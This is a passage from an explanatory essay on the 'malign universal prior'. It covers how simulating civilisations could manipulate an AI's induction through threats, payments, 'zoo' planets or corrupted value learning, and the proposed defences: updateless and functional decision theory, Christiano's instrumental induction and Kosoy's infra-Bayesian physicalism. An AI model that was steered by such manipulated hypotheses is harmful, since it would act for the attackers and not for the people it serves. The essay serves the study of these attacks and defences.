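An updateless agent doesn't ask which Ann she is. She compares the policy of complying with the policy of refusing, and adds up the effects of each in every world where someone follows it. Let w be the prior weight of Ann's own universe and v the weight of the simulators' universe. Let N be the number of simulated copies, R the payment to each, and a the value to Ann of a unit paid there compared with a unit at home. Complying is better if

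v × N × R × a > w × 1,000,000.

If the two universes have equal weight and Ann values payments in both equally, the left side is 999 × 2,000, or 1,998,000, times the weight, and she complies. Being updateless does not protect her by itself, because she multiplies the same payments by the same weights as the causal decision theorist, who also complied.

If Ann cares only about people outside simulations, a is zero and no payment will persuade her. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) looks for the correct decision in related problems without first calculating a probability of being each observer. He finds that the decision depends on whether agents are selfish or care about one another.

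A selfish Ann would comply for less. Suppose she would personally lose only 10 units if her planet's industry were lost. Her average loss from complying is then a hundredth of a unit, so she would comply for the original 1 unit. Matolcsi admits he has no really good answer for selfish people. He suspects caring about "this me" but not about one's other copies may not be a coherent preference.

The prior can also change the decision. If Wyeth is right that a trillion copies together need not weigh more than one, Ann should set N to 1. Complying then brings her 2,000 units against a million, so she refuses.

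An error in the other direction would make her easy to cheat. Suppose the program for the simulators' universe is 10 bits shorter than the program for hers, so her prior gives it 1,024 times the weight. With one simulated copy and one payment of 2,000 units, the offer is then worth as much to her as 2,048,000 units in her own universe. She complies, and simulators who think the two universes are equally real get a million units for 2,000. The commenter who imagined the aliens' promise argued that any prior wrong by a few orders of magnitude invites this kind of scam. A causal decision theorist would overestimate the probability of being in the simulation, and an updateless one would overvalue the offer.

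The other commenter replied that simulators would face the same obstacles here as in Christiano's argument. The first commenter eventually agreed that the scam was unlikely in practice, because a real superintelligence could reconsider its prior and would think about such cases for a long time before settling on a formal method.

A critic raised the same difficulty with Matolcsi's claim that expected values are real and probabilities are not, since expected values still need weights for the different worlds. Matolcsi thought there might be an objective measure of how real each world is. The critic thought we choose our prior over worlds somewhat as we choose our ethics, with mathematical facts making some choices more natural than others. On the critic's view, nobody can show that Ann's factor of 1,024 is a mistake, and the question of whether the simulators cheated her has no answer.

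### Refusing in advance

Unlike the other calculations, functional decision theory takes into account that the simulators chose to run the simulations because of what they expected Ann to do. A commenter on Wyeth's post used this reasoning to explain why he would not do what the simulators wanted. They would try to invade his prior if and only if he would act as though they had.

Suppose the simulators offer no reward, but threaten to take 2,000 units from every simulated Ann who refuses. A causal decision theorist expects to lose an average of 1,998 units if she refuses and 1,000 if she complies, so she complies. A functional decision theorist chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere, including in the simulators' predictions. If that output is to refuse, simulators who foresee it have nothing to gain by simulating her, so they don't, and the real Ann,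 now the only one, keeps her million units. If the output is to comply, the simulators go ahead and the real Ann loses them.

The commenter argued that the probability that Ann is in such a simulation depends on how she would respond to being in one. If her procedure takes no account of the simulators, the probability is zero, and the 99.9 per cent she assigned was correct only for someone who would comply with them.

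Elga's Dr. Evil faces a similar threat. His enemies can't breach his battlestation, so they create a duplicate of him and threaten to torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. If Dr. Evil thinks he might be the duplicate, he has a strong reason to surrender. But if his enemies had known that he and any duplicate would refuse to surrender, they would have had no reason to make one.

Refusing protects Ann only if the simulators predict it and change their plans as a result. Suppose that, with probability e, they run the 999 simulations and carry out the punishments anyway. If Ann counts her copies' losses as her own, she loses e × 1,998,000 units on average by refusing and a million by complying, so she should refuse only if e is below about one half. A policy of refusing won't deter a civilisation that simulates people out of curiosity, but such a civilisation has no reason to punish her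 for refusing.

The reply is weaker against simulators who offer payments. If they foresee that Ann will accept, 999 copies come into existence and each receives 2,000 units. If Ann values that total at more than a million, she has no reason to prevent this, and under functional decision theory she should take the deal. Refusing protects her from simulators who would make things worse for her or whose payments she does not value.

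### When the belief itself is corrupted

One participant in the same discussion doubted that any decision theory could help. Ann has to know what situation she is in before she can apply functional decision theory or any other, and she gets that knowledge from her prior. If the prior is malign, the beliefs it gives her still seem to her like ordinary beliefs about how the world works. She can't decide to act independently of them on the grounds that they were manipulated to harm her, because that suspicion would be a belief from the same prior.

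The participant suggested leaving simulations out of the story. In this version, Ann is going about her day when her model of the world, which she can't inspect, starts predicting that nearly every available action will lose her ten billion units. She can't refuse to give in to a threat, because she doesn't know anyone is making one.

The commenter who had proposed refusal answered that a model of the world includes a model of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, someone who knows she takes one box will think it very unlikely that the predictor foresaw her taking both. Her knowledge of her own decision procedure changes her beliefs about the world. Similarly, an agent can ask which world she would be in if her procedure ignored the simulators, and then exclude the worlds they made to influence her. This involves a logical counterfactual, a supposition about what would follow if a fixed computation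 had a different output. The commenter conceded that nobody had formalised logical counterfactuals, and the objector never accepted that the proposal had a clear meaning.

The answer seems to work if Ann's hypotheses describe who is making a prediction come true and why. Someone reasoning in words about Christiano's argument has hypotheses like that. The answer fails if she only has a program that has been right so far and now predicts disaster, because she can't connect the disaster to her own policy without understanding the program. Solomonoff induction is like the second case, because it keeps or discards programs based only on their output.

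### Natural Earths and zoos

The other possibility is to repair the predictor. In 2016 and 2017, several researchers looked for an inductor whose beliefs would be safe to act on. Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a series of such repairs, each of which runs into a new problem.

The first repair is a naturalized inductor, which accounts for an inductor reading the data and so might cancel the anthropic update. But aliens could then build so many inductors of the same kind that most of those receiving the same data would be theirs.

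Taylor argues that the aliens could influence the inductor even if it learned to recognise simulations and disregard them. They could use some of the many galaxies to build "zoos", real planets that resemble the ones where life evolves naturally. In the zoos, nanobots would influence the person in the sealed room whose conclusions the inductor has to predict. Most physical Earths would then be zoos, and on most of them the inductor would be right to predict the aliens' message.

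A natural Earth can still affect more of the universe than a zoo can. Taylor therefore considers an inductor that gives more weight to places where decisions have larger consequences. If there were 999 zoos for each natural Earth, but a million times as much at stake on the natural Earth as in a zoo, the natural Earth would outweigh all the zoos combined, just as the unsimulated case did for Ann.

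To do this, the inductor needs a measure of importance before it has learned anything about the world, and the aliens can exploit any mistake in that measure. Suppose some barren region of space has too much weight under the measure. The aliens could give each zoo control of a piece of that region, which would take very few of their resources. If each piece has a weight of 10,000, the zoos together count for almost ten million, ten times as much as the natural Earth. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the measure right in advance, and so was Christiano when she discussed it with him.

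She also considered penalising computation, which might rule out zoos because they require a whole surrounding universe. She didn't expect the speed prior to achieve this, because a short, fast program might be able to reason in general terms about how likely Earth is to be in a zoo without representing the aliens' universe. A commenter asked how such a program could know what the aliens would make the zoos output unless it simulated them.

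Christiano suggested that neural networks without weight sharing, an extreme case, were probably safe. Each step of the calculation in such a network has its own parameters, and training has to set every one correctly. A long calculation therefore needs a long description, and a few short rules can no longer produce a whole civilisation. Most useful networks do share weights, however, and Taylor left open whether the same argument could cover them.

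### Using induction only as an instrument

A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that nobody has to design the measure of importance separately, because an agent that chooses by consequences and has the correct utility function already gives more weight to worlds where its decision matters more. For example, if Ann knows that barren space is worthless, aliens can't make a zoo matter more to her by adding a lot of it.

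Christiano made a related proposal in the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. He thought only a decision-theoretic approach had much hope of ruling out malign hypotheses, because they would otherwise keep the advantage they get from aiming at influential decisions. In his proposal, an agent with a utility function chooses the act with the highest expected utility given that act. The agent uses Solomonoff induction only instrumentally, when induction suggests ways its decision is correlated with utility.

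AIXI predicts its own stream of observations, which simulators can imitate, whereas Christiano's agent predicts how much value the world will contain given each action it could take. The definition of utility may still use something like the universal prior to weight possible worlds, but this weighting no longer favours worlds that contain the agent's particular experiences. As Christiano put it, malign hypotheses may dominate his expectations about his own experiences without dominating the things he considers morally valuable.

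Suppose that simulators hold 99.9 per cent of the weight among programs that predict Ann's camera, and she is deciding whether to release a vaccine. Under the old method, she predicts what the camera will show, and the simulators make it show a disaster. Under Christiano's, she predicts how many people will be healthy, counting everyone whose fate depends on a decision like hers. If the simulators have built only a camera's view and a few minutes of Ann's life, their version contains hardly any people to count. To influence her to the same degree, they would have to create a population as large as the real one, which again raises the question of whether influencing her is worth the resources.

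The proposal gives up the generality that people wanted from the universal prior. Solomonoff induction was supposed to be a method of learning that is useful whatever the learner cares about. Christiano acknowledged that anyone who wants induction to remain a basic part of intelligent reasoning, and not just a step in pursuing a known goal, needs a different approach.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

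Kosoy's approach keeps learning and goals closer together but changes what hypotheses are about. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) sets out a formal theory of agents that regard themselves as part of the world. Alexander Appel did not always share Kosoy's concern, and writes in *Summary of the Acausal Attack Issue for AIXI* (2021) that he at first doubted both that the attack was a problem and that it worked through bridge rules.

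Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of uncertainty for agents too small to include an exact description of their world among their hypotheses. Such an agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, and judges each policy by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set. In the physicalist version, each hypothesis covers both the state of the physical world and what every program would output if run. An agent can be uncertain about these outputs, as it can about the hundredth digit of pi, because it hasn't computed them.

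From these joint beliefs, a mathematical operation called the bridge transform works out which programs the universe is running. Suppose that a program outputs either 0 or 1. If the physical world would look exactly the same in both cases, there is no sign that the universe runs the program. Now suppose that a lamp would be red with a probability of 0.9 if the output were 0, and 0.2 if it were 1, and green otherwise. The two distributions overlap by

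min(0.9, 0.2) + min(0.1, 0.8) = 0.3.

The universe therefore runs the program with probability at least 0.7. The theory gives only a lower limit because a closer look at the world might reveal more signs of the program.

Kosoy explains that an ordinary probability distribution doesn't work here, because if the agent is already sure what a program outputs, the question of whether the world contains that output becomes trivial. For example, the answer to whether the universe is running 2 + 2 is always yes.

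The agent finds itself by applying the transform to its own source code. It is wherever the universe runs that code, and its memories and observations are the code's inputs, so no hypothesis needs a bridge rule. In the earlier example of Ann's camera, removing the bridge rule shortens the honest program by 700 bits, more than the simulators' lead of 542. Kosoy says in the AXRP interview that simpler bridge rules might easily shorten the simulators' programs by 100 bits, which would multiply their weight by 2^100 and leave an AI practically certain that it is in a simulation.

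Kosoy has called the theory a formal version of updateless decision theory with some extra detail. One difference is how the two handle false memories. An ordinary updateless agent takes responsibility for what its procedure would do on any input, even if someone runs it with an invented past. Kosoy and Appel found that such an agent can't be guaranteed to learn, because learning requires it to trust its memory. Their agent takes responsibility for an action only if the universe also ran its code at every earlier point in the history it remembers. Simulators can still satisfy that condition by running the agent from the beginning.

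Attacks therefore remain possible, but Kosoy and Appel expect malign hypotheses to lose their overwhelming advantage. An agent could then protect itself by acting only when all the hypotheses it takes seriously agree, since the benign one would be among them.

### The price of physicalism

The theory requires an agent to regard a universe that runs more programs as at least as good as one that runs fewer, an odd consequence that Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. In a comment on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy gives the example of a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Having neither must be the worst outcome, and having both must be the best. Death is then the worst thing that can happen to a selfish agent, and an extra copy of the agent can never make the outcome worse, however miserable the copy is.

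This would make the agent indifferent to simulators who threatened to create suffering copies of it, because it could not count their creation as a loss. But people think some lives are worse than none, so an AI that obeyed the principle would not share their values. Kosoy and Appel think the practical damage might be small, because the AI would go wrong mainly when choosing between the destruction of everything and something worse. A year later, Kosoy wrote that this was still the strongest objection to the theory, and that every solution she knew meant accepting something philosophically strange.

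Kosoy and Appel's suggested measure of loss for a selfish agent also changes the earlier calculation, because it counts only the best-off copy when several exist. Suppose that Ann and her 999 simulated copies live in the same universe, and that the million units are hers to enjoy. The best-off copy has a million units if she refuses and 2,000 if she complies, so she refuses however many copies there are. But simulators could win her over by giving more than a million units to a single copy, which would take far fewer units than giving that much to every copy. Kosoy and Appel call this measure somewhat arbitrary, and the theory allows others.

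Kosoy hopes that physicalism will also bring an AI and its user to the same beliefs. Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same prior and know each other's conclusions must agree. Cartesian agents don't meet the theorem's conditions, because each starts from its own point of view. This is how the Holy One could believe in simulators when the milkmaid didn't. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would have to agree, but she hasn't proved it.

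Kosoy thinks some Cartesian agents might discover physicalism for themselves by finding a hypothesis that is in effect a physicalist agent trying to predict their observations. She warns that this could leave them worse off, because the agent inside the hypothesis would have its own goals.

A commenter on Xu's post doubted that programmers would have such fine control over how an AI forms hypotheses. The commenter preferred to make the AI averse to revising its whole worldview because of arguments about simulations, and to have it stop and ask for help when it was inclined to do so. Kosoy thought some training of this kind was conceivable but not simple.

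### Where Kosoy and Christiano disagree

Christiano doubted that removing bridge rules would be enough to bring the honest hypothesis within reach of a confidence threshold, whereas Kosoy thought that without them a malign hypothesis would have no explanatory advantage over the true one.

They came closer to agreeing when Christiano described his instrumental proposal. Kosoy said that physicalism already does something similar, since its agents have no expectations about their own future experiences, only a rule for evaluating policies. Christiano answered that any approach that evaluates policies by their consequences seemed fine to him, and that he might not understand how a physicalist agent differed from other agents that do this. By the end, they seemed to agree about which agents would be safe but disagree about why. Kosoy attributes the safety to the absence of bridge rules, while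 Christiano attributes it to the agent no longer acting on predictions of what it will see.

Wentworth went further than Kosoy and expected the whole problem to disappear once researchers understood how an agent can reason about a world that contains the agent. He thought infra-Bayesianism might be an example of that understanding. Christiano doubted this too, and suggested that replacing Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle, which handles self-reference well, would leave the same problem.

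### Learning what to value

All these replies assume that the agent knows what it values. Ann needs to know that her planet is worth a million units before she can weigh it against a payment, and Christiano's agent needs a utility function before it can use induction to increase its utility. The assumption does not hold for an AI that has to learn its values from people, as in Kosoy's story of the "mumans".

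Someone asked Kosoy why this was a problem for a real AI, since Mu can tamper only with the AIs it simulates. If an AI's policy is to ignore the possibility that it is in a simulation, simulated AIs will learn the wrong values, but a real one will study real humans and learn the right ones. Kosoy replied that the AI's designers would have to specify formally which hypotheses it should ignore, and nobody knows how to do that. The questioner accepted this.

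The AI can't settle the matter by comparing stakes either. Suppose it gives 99.9 per cent weight to the hypothesis that its teachers want what Mu wants, and 0.1 per cent to the hypothesis that they want what humans want. Ann could compare 1 unit with a million because she measured both by her own values. The AI has two sets of values and no common unit for them, so it can't say how much more is at stake if the second hypothesis is true.

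A commenter on Taylor's post outlined a partial defence in two stages. The first would let hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code using few bits, so that "find the place where this code is running" becomes a short instruction and the honest hypothesis stays competitive. The second would restrict what the AI tries to learn. The malign hypothesis loses weight whenever the AI observes it to be wrong, so it must usually agree with the honest one about what the teacher does. The AI could therefore give little importance to the periods where they differ.

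Suppose the hypotheses make the same predictions about the next month but diverge five years from now. The AI could learn what its teacher is trying to achieve by the end of the month, such as keeping a laboratory secure or keeping an option open, without learning what she ultimately wants. Another participant thought this was a decent approach for anyone willing to settle for these intermediate goals and use the AI to help build a better AI.

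Kosoy has since designed a protocol called PreDCA, which relies on physicalism to identify an AI's user and infer what that user values. In 2022 she considered it the most promising route to alignment she knew of. A critic argued that simulators could attack in so many ways that no training procedure could guarantee safety. A defender answered that cryptographers face just as many possible attacks and still have protocols proven to resist them all, though those proofs rest on assumptions about what an attacker can compute.

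Christiano and Kosoy agree that a gap remains when an agent has to infer its utility function. Christiano wrote that something like the universal prior plays a part in every credible proposal for recovering a utility function. He thought an agent that defines its utility by applying induction to its own experiences, for example by learning what a particular human wants, would be open to attack again, with or without bridge rules. Simulators who can manipulate its predictions about that human can choose what it comes to value.
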